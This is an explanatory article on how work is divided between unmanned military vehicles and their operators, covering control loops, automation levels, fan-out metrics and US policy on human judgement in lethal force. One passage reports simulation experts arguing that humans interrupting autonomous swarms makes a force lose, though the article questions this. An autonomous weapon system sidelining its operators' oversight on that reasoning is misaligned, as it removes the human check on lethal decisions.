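# Dividing work between robots and human operators: span of control and when robots should ask for help

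## What the vehicle, the operator and the link each do

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground machine that travels with nobody on board. Its operators may sit in a trailer beside the runway or in an office on another continent, and they exchange messages with the vehicle, usually by radio or satellite. An unmanned military system therefore consists of the vehicle, the operator and the communications link between them. The vehicle, the operator or both carry out each task in a mission, and the link has to carry the messages they exchange.

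The Predator and the smaller Shadow, two American aircraft used heavily in the wars of the early 2000s, each needed a crew of two, as Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noted in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007). Defence planners wanted one person to run several aircraft instead. The number of vehicles for which one operator is responsible at once is the operator's span of control. "Responsible" here refers to who performs a function, not to who is legally or morally accountable. At a workshop in November 2004, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory listed a wider span of control, "one on many", among the reasons for making military machines more autonomous. His other reasons were better survival, less data on the link, a lighter supervisory load and more freedom in how commanders use the machines (National Research Council, *Interfaces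 for Ground and Air Military Robots*, 2005).

One operator can hope to run several vehicles only because none of them needs a person to steer it all the time. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes now and then while a computer does the continuous steering. According to Cummings and colleagues, every unmanned aircraft in the American inventory in 2007 already worked this way to some degree. The degree varies a great deal, including from task to task within a single flight.

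### Four loops in one flight

On an ordinary reconnaissance flight, an unmanned aircraft leaves its base, flies a few hundred kilometres to a stretch of road, films it for several hours and comes home. Cummings and colleagues describe this work as a set of nested control loops. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring what is happening, comparing it with what should be happening and correcting the difference. The inner loops deal with physics from moment to moment, and the outer ones with the purpose of the flight.

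The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. A gust lifts one wing, and something has to bring it down again. An autopilot can do this with sensors and a processor on board, in which case nothing needs to cross the link from one second to the next. A person can also do it, with a control stick and a view from the aircraft's camera. Then the picture and the instrument readings have to travel down and the stick movements have to travel up, without a break and without much delay. That is a lot to ask of a link. The Defense Science Board, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), warned that people often cannot react fast enough, or overcome the lag in the network, to steer a vehicle safely. (The Board is a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense.)

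Navigation sits around this loop and covers reaching the waypoints, arriving over the road on time, and staying out of no-fly zones and away from air defences. An aircraft with the waypoints in its memory can fly them by itself. An operator can navigate by sending one heading after another, or can leave the flying to the aircraft and send a new route only when something changes, such as when an air traffic controller closes a block of airspace. When the route is stored on board, the link carries position reports down and an occasional short message up. Losing the link for several minutes then does little harm, provided the route is still good when the link returns.

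The outermost loop is the management of the mission and the payload, which on this flight is the camera. It covers decisions such as where to point the camera, whether the truck parked on the verge matters, and whether to stay another hour. Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that such decisions need judgement, experience and abstract reasoning that automation in general could not supply. This is now the most outdated part of their account. Five years later the Defense Science Board reported that software could already recognise well-specified objects under favourable conditions, and could mark areas of interest for a human analyst under less favourable ones. The load on the link also depends on who does this work. If a person judges the pictures, the aircraft has to send them down, and they need far more capacity than commands do. If the aircraft sorts them first, it can send only the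 few that deserve a look.

A fourth loop monitors the health of the system: fuel, engine, sensors and software. The vehicle, the operator or both can do this. Cummings and colleagues draw this loop with a dashed line because people attend to it only intermittently, and hardly at all when they are busy. Software on board can check continuously, and the Defense Science Board expected it to find and repair faults faster than a person would. The Board cited a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a small-scale F-18 adapted in flight to the loss of a wing. The link carries readings and alarms down to the operator and instructions up to the vehicle. If the link itself fails, no message can tell the vehicle so, and it has to detect the loss alone and follow instructions it already holds, such as returning to base.

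### Why an inner failure defeats the outer loops

Each outer loop depends on the loops inside it, but not the reverse. An aircraft with a broken camera can still follow its route home, but one that cannot stay in the air can neither follow a route nor film a road. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reported that the crew of a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, flew it by remote control for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing. The United States then destroyed the aircraft. A crew in that position can only work on the innermost loop, which is flying the aircraft.

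The failure can also pass through the operator's attention, even if nothing on the aircraft breaks. Flying by hand is demanding, and Cummings and colleagues argue that it leaves the operator little spare capacity to split between navigation and the mission. It is worse when the operator makes the opposite mistake and becomes absorbed in the camera while the aircraft still needs flying, which puts an outer loop ahead of an inner one. They blame "numerous Predator crashes" on this mistake. They do not count those crashes or break them down by cause, so the claim shows that the danger is real but not how common it is.

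Anyone who wants to relieve the operator should therefore automate the innermost control loop, motion control, first and work outward. Cummings and colleagues reviewed the research on one person controlling several vehicles and found that every experiment had handed motion control entirely to an autopilot, and that none of the researchers had discussed the choice. Autopilots were by then available on every unmanned aircraft. Some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle, which Cummings and colleagues attributed mostly to culture.

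### Predator and Global Hawk

Two aircraft of the same period show how differently designers can divide the same four loops. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes the control system of each. A Predator pilot took off and landed by hand. In between, the pilot could keep flying by hand or let the aircraft fly itself from waypoint to waypoint. The crew also aimed the camera and the laser that marks a target for a weapon by hand. People therefore did all the work in the outermost loop, and during takeoff and landing they also did the work in the innermost loop.

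Operators of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, planned nearly everything before it moved, including the route and the places to photograph. After a single keystroke, the aircraft would taxi to the runway, take off, carry out the mission, return and land. According to the National Research Council, the main work left for the "pilot" (the Council's quotation marks) was to answer air traffic control and watch the status data the aircraft sent back.

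During reconnaissance, two people look after one Global Hawk, just as with the Predator. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk*, a fact sheet with text from 2014, lists a remote crew of three. One pilot at the aircraft's base launches and recovers it, and a second pilot and a sensor operator run the mission in between. The mission pilot watches the health of the aircraft, changes its track and talks to controllers and other aircraft. The sensor operator assigns targets to the sensors, revises the collection plan during the flight and checks the quality of the images. Automating the flying changed the pilot's work but left the crew the same size, because people still had to do the remaining jobs in the outer loops.

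The crews look much the same now. Air & Space Forces Magazine's almanac entry *RQ-4 Global Hawk* still lists two pilots and a sensor operator. Only nine of the aircraft remain in the American fleet, and Congress has delayed their retirement until at least 2030. The magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* entry lists a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground control station.

The work of take-off and landing has changed. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes remote split operations, in which a ground station near the theatre of war handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies everything in between over links that reach beyond the horizon. Launch crews had to travel to the theatre just for take-offs and landings. Nieberg (2026), in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*, reports that these are now automated and that an ordinary crew can control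 them by satellite from anywhere. The Air Force no longer has to send a launch crew, but it still needs two people for the mission.

### Consent, veto and levels of automation

A person and a machine can share a task in several ways. Suppose software on the reconnaissance aircraft detects a vehicle on a side road and works out a detour to film it. Under management by consent, the machine proposes the detour and does nothing until a person approves. Under management by exception, or veto, the machine announces the detour and carries it out unless a person stops it within a set time.

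Consent and veto differ most when the operator doesn't respond, whether because she is busy with another aircraft or because the link has dropped. The aircraft then stays on its route under consent but turns under veto. The designer's choice therefore determines whether the likely mistake is failing to turn when the aircraft should or turning when it shouldn't.

Consent and veto are two steps on a longer scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known one in 1978, with ten levels. Cummings and colleagues merged the ten into six groups for their own comparison of studies:

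| Group | Levels on the 1978 scale | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | The person does everything; the computer gives no help |
| II | 2 | The computer lays out a complete set of options; the person chooses |
| III | 3 | The computer narrows the options to a selection; the person chooses |
| IV | 4 and 5 | The computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves (consent) |
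| V | 6 | The computer suggests one option and carries it out unless the person objects in time (veto) |
| VI | 7 to 10 | The computer decides and acts without the person |

Cummings and colleagues sensibly graded each loop rather than the whole vehicle, but a single loop's grade can change during a flight. Based on the National Research Council's description, a Predator's motion control would be grade I during take-off and grade VI an hour later, when the autopilot is flying between waypoints.

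### The Defense Science Board's alternative

That problem is one reason why the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon in 2012 to give up levels of autonomy. Planners had been using the levels as development goals, as though each new vehicle should reach a higher level than the last. The Board argued that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at the same time, and that each can divide the work between person and computer differently. It also argued that planners had focused on the computer rather than on how computer and operator work together, and that the resulting gaps had to be filled with extra staff. The Board objected to this use of the levels more than to Sheridan's scale itself, which it took to be a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment.

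The Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers explicitly allocate each function and examine the result from three perspectives. One is the level of command. The operator of a vehicle handles movement, sensors, communications and status. A section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. Most automation had gone to the vehicle operator's level. Commanders' staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software is well suited to that job.

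The division of work also depends on the phase of the mission. Before launch, software can work out routes and fallback plans, and people can set limits on what the vehicle may do alone. In flight, software can watch for changes that make the plan obsolete. Afterwards, the vehicle can fly home, land and start processing its data. The Board found that most of the effort so far had gone into the part of the mission where everything goes to plan.

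The last side is a set of five trade-offs across the whole system, and the Board illustrated several of them with the Predator and similar aircraft:

- **The best result in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones.** Planners had expected to keep about 20 unmanned aircraft patrols in the air. Demand rose to 85, around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.
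- **Efficiency in following a plan against thoroughness in checking it.** A system that saves effort by assuming that the plan still holds may fail to notice when it no longer does.
- **Central against distributed control.** Spreading decisions over many units allows each to act on its own situation, but somebody has to coordinate them.
- **The close view against the wide view.** The Predator's growing output of data required 30% more analysts, and only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.
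- **Short-term against long-term goals.** A vehicle that takes over immediate tasks frees people for the larger aims of the mission. The Board thought that 30% of the Predator's operating costs could come down if the aircraft did its own take-offs and landings.

The figure of 170 shows why the phrase "crew of two" is misleading, since most of the people an unmanned aircraft needs work far from its controls. As a design method, the framework is looser than the levels it was meant to replace. It gives a designer questions to ask about each function but leaves the answers open, and the Board called it a candidate and a point of departure. It does not cover how many vehicles an operator should have or which decisions a person must keep.

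There are three main views on those points. The first is that the operator's attention is the scarce resource and each operator should have as many vehicles as possible. Researchers estimate this number as fan-out, the average number of robots one person can keep usefully active. The second is that a person should decide before each consequential action, above all the use of a weapon, even if this slows the system down or keeps the span of control small. The third is that the vehicle should work alone for as long as it can and, when it cannot go on, send a help request, which is a message asking a person for information, a decision or a takeover.

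## The case for giving each operator as many vehicles as possible

The argument for a wide span of control begins with staffing, because an unmanned aircraft often needs more people at its controls than a fighter has in its cockpit. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, counted three operators for most unmanned aircraft: a pilot, a sensor operator, and a mission commander who deals with air traffic controllers and the people who want the pictures. The F/A-18E Super Hornet, a Navy fighter, flies a wider range of missions with one person.

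The work is also unevenly divided among the three. While an aircraft circles over a target, the autopilot flies it and the pilot may have nothing to do, but the sensor operator moves the camera from one object to the next without a pause. On a flight to map a wide area, the whole crew can be close to idle once the aircraft is up. When troops under fire need support, everyone is busy. According to Sibley and colleagues, the military assigns the same crew to all these flights, largely because it worries about emergencies. Sibley and colleagues would rather have a pool of operators share the tasks of many vehicles and move to wherever the work is. That would make use of the idle hours, but the worry about emergencies is fair, since a pool sized for an average day will be too small on a day with many emergencies.

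Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, estimated how many pilots the Air Force would need to keep 50 Reaper patrols in the air. At ten pilots per patrol, plus 70 for the aircraft flying to and from their stations, that took 570 pilots. If one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, 250 would be enough. If software also ran half of the patrols, with a pilot only monitoring each, the number would fall to 150, or 74% below the starting point (the slide gives 64%, which does not match its own totals). The briefing cited container ports as a precedent, with four operators per crane in an old harbour and one operator for six cranes in an automated one. But a port is a closed yard that engineers laid out for the cranes, and the cranes do not come under fire.

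The briefing gave 2012 as the date for the step to 250 pilots. Cook and Smallman (2013) wrote in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that the attempt to have one Predator crew control several aircraft had met with "limited success". They added that existing control stations were already straining to support one vehicle at a time.

The Defense Science Board reported that by 2012 the Air Force had called manning its unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem. The Board thought one operator could manage several vehicles if software took over take-off, landing and navigation and a person still made critical decisions such as releasing a weapon. But giving each operator more vehicles would not relieve the analysts, who made up about a third of the staff behind these aircraft. The Board also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the idea that a machine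 can take a person's place while everyone else's work stays the same.

Cheap drones have made the shortage of operators more obvious. *El US Army quiere que sus drones entiendan al comandante*, an article in the Spanish newspaper La Razón, reports that the US Army's 101st Airborne Division has a prototype drone that costs $740 to build, while a simple drone ambush can occupy up to four soldiers. Trent Emeneker, formerly of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, says in Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says* that the Army and the Marine Corps each train dozens of drone operators a year but need thousands.

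The Pentagon has asked for roughly $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in its 2027 budget, up from about $225 million a year earlier, according to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*. It is also working on ways for one operator to direct several systems at once. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a Pentagon statement on one such project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

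### The argument from speed

Speed is another reason to want less human involvement, besides needing fewer people. The Autonomy Community of Interest (2015), a Pentagon research group, listed manpower first among the motives for its work and rapid response second. The argument for speed is that a person who has to approve each step slows the machine down, however many people are available.

SESU, a programme the Army runs with DARPA, simulates a company of 200 to 300 soldiers reinforced by large numbers of drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* quotes an expert on the programme, who spoke to a conference panel under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. He said that when software controlled the simulated swarms, "the humans constantly want to interrupt them." Sending a person a picture of the target and waiting for them to press a button was "an eternity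 at machine speed", he said, and a side that slowed its software to human speed would lose.

The panel also complained that if people keep telling software what to do, it will use only the tactics they already know. Software that plays through a battle thousands of times can find good tactics that no person has thought of.

This is testimony, and the article does not report how many interruptions there were, how many seconds they took, or how the same battle turned out with and without them. The simulated world was also much simpler than a real battlefield, and the article acknowledges that software could not yet do the same job outside the simulation. Some interruptions may be right, because the person sometimes notices something the software has missed.

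The two arguments support slightly different designs. Slow robots that need a little attention once an hour would be good enough if the goal is to use fewer operators. People who want speed will object to a compulsory approval even if every vehicle has its own operator. Both arguments still support designing vehicles to do more for each minute of a person's time.

### From human attention to a number of robots

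Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, quantified that idea. Their paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) describes robots that need no people as an interesting but marginal goal. It argues that people want "effective servants", and that a good servant takes up little of its master's attention.

A robot's usefulness generally declines after its operator turns away, for example because it reaches the end of its instructions or gets stuck behind a tree. Its neglect time is how long it takes for its performance to drop below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each turn, including working out what has happened to it. Olsen and Goodrich divided the interaction time by the sum of the two to get the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If that share is a fifth, the person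 can run five such robots. *Plan or not* (2014) used this approach for a search-and-rescue task and obtained a fan-out of 1.66 robots per operator when the robots could not plan and 2.30 when they could. Those values correspond to about 60% and 43% of the operator's time per robot.

A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), replaced neglect time with something easier to observe. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command before it stops or gets a new one. Suppose that each interaction takes IT seconds and produces AT seconds of activity. An operator who never rests completes one interaction every IT seconds, so each second of attention produces AT / IT seconds of robot activity. The average number of robots active at any moment is therefore

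FO = AT / IT

where FO is the fan-out. Activity time is not the same as neglect time, because a robot may keep moving while its operator is dealing with it. Let O be the share of the interaction time in which the robot is also active, and NT the neglect time. Then

AT = O × IT + NT

Olsen and Wood illustrated the two extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car is almost always moving while the driver steers it, so O is close to 1. It can hardly be neglected, so NT is close to zero. Activity time is therefore about equal to interaction time and the fan-out is about 1, meaning one person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing during set-up, so O is zero, but it may run for months after one day of set-up. If it runs for 60 days, one technician who does nothing else can keep 60 robots running.

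Putting the second equation into the first gives FO = O + NT / IT. Since O cannot exceed 1, activity during the interaction is worth at most one extra robot, and any larger gain has to come from the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. An aircraft that works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, during half of which it is still useful, has a fan-out of 5.5. If the operator needs only one minute, the fan-out is 10.5. (When O equals 1, the formula is the one that Olsen and Goodrich had proposed.)

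### Racing robots through a maze

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it got stuck. Videotapes of people using the robot showed that the results were consistently too high because users redirected it early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it only short trips when they did not trust it to get round an obstacle. The SESU expert complained about this behaviour, but some of these users were right to step in, because the robot was heading into a trap that it could not see.

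Interaction time is even harder to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking, so Olsen and Wood measured the other two quantities instead. They timed how long a robot stayed active after each command. To measure fan-out, they gave people more robots than they could handle and counted at regular intervals how many were active. They then divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. They could not check this figure against a direct measurement, so they tested the equation indirectly, by checking whether interaction effort stayed the same when the robots changed but the controls did not, as it should.

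The robots had to search a maze and touch every target in it, and the screen showed only the parts a robot had already visited. The user steered each robot by dragging a small square to where the robot should go. "Simple" robots headed straight for the square and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots bounced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. "Plan" robots could see a certain distance around them and worked out the shortest path within that distance.

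The first volunteers were students who worked alone for a fee, and some made little effort. Olsen and Wood then switched to races with cash prizes, which produced much higher and more uniform results. In the first competition, eight people ran eight races each, with 18 robots, 10 targets and obstacles over 35% of the maze. The second was identical except that obstacles covered 22%.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Activity time | Effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Activity time | Effort |
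|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Better robots more than tripled the fan-out in the first competition, while the effort stayed near 3. Effort did not differ by a statistically significant amount between robot types in either competition. An easier maze let the planning robots work longer on each command, and one person kept an average of nine active.

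The steady effort is only the average time between commands. Activity time is the total activity divided by the number of commands, and fan-out is the total activity divided by the length of the race, so activity time divided by fan-out is the length of the race divided by the number of commands. People therefore gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, and better robots did more with each command. That supports the equation, but the "effort" includes any time when the user was daydreaming or had no reason to give a command.

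A third competition repeated the first on a lower-resolution screen, so users had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by 46% for the simple robots, 25% for the bounce robots and 26% for the planning robots. The measure reflected the worse display, as Olsen and Wood hoped. But the uneven rise did not fit their equation, since all three types had the same controls. They attribute this to the fan-out of the simple robots, which had dropped to 1.12. At that level a person is more or less driving a single robot, and spends the time entering commands rather than planning.

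In the fourth competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so its activity time is shorter. The fan-out of the bounce robots fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at the highest, which was five times as fast. For the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one moving all the time. Effort for the bounce robots also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood took this as a sign that each interaction takes longer when there are more active robots to watch and switch between. If so, doubling the activity time will less than double the fan-out.

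The speed test also shows why a higher fan-out does not always mean a better result. If the active robots moved at their set speed, the bounce robots together covered about 80% more ground per second at the highest speed than at the lowest, even though far fewer were active. A commander who wanted the area searched quickly would prefer the faster fleet, despite its lower fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich had noted a year earlier that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but does not help if the aim is to reach a target soon.

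The task can also limit fan-out, an effect Olsen and Wood call task saturation. For example, two robots will not reach a single target faster than one. In early trials all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, so the researchers spread them around the edge of the maze, which they admitted was less realistic for a search. Even then, fewer robots were active towards the end of a run, when little was left to find. Fan-out therefore depends on the robots, the display and the task together, so the figure of 9.09 does not apply to aircraft over a road.

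### How to raise the fan-out

A designer can widen the span of control by letting the robot work unattended for longer or by shortening each interaction. According to the equation, doubling the neglect time has the same effect as halving the interaction time. In practice, improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a very long time, but its operator would spend so long writing the orders that the gain would disappear.

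They divide an interaction into four parts, each of which a designer can shorten separately:

- **Choosing a robot.** The system can present the robots in turn, as a security desk cycles through its cameras, but then the one in trouble has to wait. It can also pick the robot that seems to need help most. That works badly if the measure of need is poor, and a robot with a broken wheel keeps coming to the top of the list when the best course is to abandon it.
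- **Understanding its situation.** Someone who switches to a new robot sees what its camera sees, but not what is beside or behind it. A display that keeps this information in view saves time. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that this part, more than any other, sets an upper limit on fan-out however capable the robots are. It is worse in a mixed fleet, because the operator also has to recall what each type can do.
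- **Deciding what it should do.** Software can suggest a route. A bad suggestion costs time, though, and an operator in a hurry may accept it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias.
- **Giving the order.** An operator thinks in terms of places and actions, and loses time when the controls demand headings and speeds instead.

A designer can also let the operator command many robots with one order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, points out that this raises fan-out by spreading the interaction time over all the robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which used large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks in which adding robots never stopped helping. Shared orders only work while the robots can usefully do the same thing. Once each has its own problem, the operator must deal with them one by one, and if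 several need attention in the same minute, some have to wait. Because fan-out is an average, it does not show how long they wait.

Better software alone will not lengthen the time a robot works unattended, because the operator also has to trust it. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who did not trust a robot, or did not understand what it could do, set it cautious goals and stepped in sooner, so its extra ability went unused. The simulated robots in the maze tests were easier to trust because they never crashed, fell into a hole or hit each other. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less, which would shorten their activity times. They thought the equation would still hold, and under it shorter activity times mean a lower fan-out.

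## The case for a human decision before each consequential action

Fan-out rises when an operator spends less time on each robot, so any time the operator spends thinking lowers it. People who want a human decision before each consequential action think that some of that thinking is the reason to have an operator at all. A decision such as whether to fire on a truck needs a person who understands the situation and can be held responsible for the result. They think a commander should work out how long such decisions take before deciding how many vehicles one operator can have.

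A NATO research group on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, concluded in the mid-2000s that targeting would depend on a person who "makes the ultimate decision to engage a target" (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006, *Two Chapters of Technical Report*). The group, which had members from seven countries, reached this conclusion even though it wanted unmanned vehicles to make a military force more effective and one of its aims was a better ratio of operators to vehicles.

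### Judgement and accountability

One of the group's reasons was that targets are hard to judge. Many modern opponents mix with civilians, avoid recognisable military vehicles and use deception. Judging whether the men beside a truck are fighters may require knowing what happened in the street an hour earlier. The group thought computers could not grasp what such information means or appreciate the effects of lethal force. It also called automation "brittle" because programmers fix its rules early in the design, and the rules fail in circumstances nobody foresaw. It therefore recommended high levels of automation for rigid tasks but advised against them for command decisions in a changing situation.

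The other reason was accountability. The group argued that people who delegate tasks to a machine remain accountable for delegating them. This matters to designers because an operator can fairly answer for a strike only if she had enough information and time to judge it and a working way to stop it. An operator with ten seconds and one blurred picture would take the blame for a strike she had little control over.

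The argument from judgement depends partly on what software could do in 2006. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian munition in use since February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Nobody can now assume that a machine is unable to choose targets, though this doesn't show that the V2U chooses well. The argument from accountability would still apply if software improved, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander can answer for releasing a weapon over an area, provided she could foresee what it would do there. The case for approving each shot therefore depends mostly on the argument from judgement.

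Draper and colleagues also quote Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge of the Royal Air Force, who expected the world to reject "robotic warfare" even when technology allowed it. He thought that soldiers need an emotional connection to the battlefield to win over the local population, and that fighting at a distance cuts them off from it. He also predicted that international law would come to reject armed aircraft "controlled from 10 time zones away", but Reaper crews in the United States have flown missions overseas for years.

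### Who holds the view today

Several governments have committed to a human role, but in loose terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares their wording. One British policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight" and another to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A government could accept any of these phrases and still let a weapon choose its own targets within limits a commander had set.

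According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations are calling for rules to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons for ethical reasons. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

Some people inside the American military establishment hold a milder version of this view. In *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, written from a US Navy research centre, Galdorisi and Volner (2018) wanted designers to build machines that help an operator decide, rather than fully autonomous ones.

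O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defence bill that would keep human authority over lethal force. The provision is not law, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, and that it had not moved when Congress adjourned at the end of September.

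### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The department has not defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon is used.

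Other rules in the directive are more concrete. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

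The directive also sorts weapons by what they can do without an operator. The more autonomous ones generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them.

| Category | What the weapon can do | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Not needed |
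| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and attack targets while an operator watches and can step in | Needed, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous | Select and attack targets with no further action by an operator | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

None of this bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made the review procedure clearer but added no major new limits.

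Officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of how the military uses some weapons. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. The directive would permit less caution if the senior officials approved it.

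The directive sets no maximum number of vehicles per operator. It also doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as a reconnaissance aircraft that only films a road. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and that officials can waive the review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for the use of AI and does not mention approval of individual strikes.

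### How decisions fill an operator's hour

A simple sum with invented figures shows how human decisions limit the span of control. Suppose each vehicle raises two consequential decisions an hour, and the operator needs five minutes to judge each one. One vehicle then takes up ten minutes of every hour, and six vehicles take up all sixty. In general, if each vehicle raises d decisions an hour and each takes t minutes, the most vehicles an operator can have is

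N = 60 / (d × t)

This is Olsen and Goodrich's calculation in another form, since five minutes of attention in every thirty is a sixth of a person's time. They would try to shorten the five minutes, but someone who wants a human decision before each consequential action would treat five minutes as the minimum for a proper judgement and accept a limit of six vehicles.

In practice the number has to be lower. If the operator also spends twenty minutes an hour on the radio, on handovers and on watching the vehicles, only forty minutes remain, enough for four vehicles. The decisions will not arrive at neat intervals either. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait before each judgement begins:

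W = r × t / (2 × (1 − r))

Even if the operator has no other work, each decision waits an average of 2.5 minutes with three vehicles, 5 minutes with four and 12.5 minutes with five. With six, the decisions fill the whole hour and the queue keeps growing.

Cutting each judgement from five minutes to one would let one operator supervise thirty vehicles instead of six, but the operator would have less time to notice, for example, that a truck is an ambulance.

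### Tempo, saturation and the link

Critics, including the expert on the Army's SESU simulations, say that battles move too fast for these judgements. Galdorisi and Volner report that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, named cyberattacks, electronic attacks and large missile raids as cases where people react too slowly. Decisions can also be delayed too long when many arise at once, even if each could wait a few minutes. If twelve targets appear together and each decision takes five minutes, the operator reaches the last target after 55 minutes.

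The Pentagon has accepted part of this objection. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. These weapons may target equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not people. The case for speed is strong against a missile, which is easy to classify and may arrive within a minute. It is much weaker when a drone can circle over a truck for an hour. A supporter of human decisions can accept missile defences that fire by themselves and still require a person to decide whether to attack the truck.

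Approval at the moment of attack also needs a working link, so an enemy who can jam the link can prevent the attack. Draper and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must keep working when communications fail but may use force only when its operator authorises it, which means it cannot attack without a link.

Some weapons rely less on a communications link by having the operator decide a little earlier. According to Just Security, operators flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, until the final dive. It could then pursue the selected target even if the link failed. The operator still chooses the target, but cannot call off the dive after losing the link, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

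### Approving only certain kinds of action

An operator can have a wider span of control by approving only the decisions that matter most. Suppose one decision in four concerns the use of force, and the vehicle makes the others, such as changes of route, by itself. Each vehicle then needs 2.5 minutes of the operator's time per hour instead of ten, so one operator can supervise at most 24 vehicles instead of six.

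Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, though, and they can get it wrong. For example, they might class a change of route as minor, when it could take an armed drone away from the convoy it is protecting.

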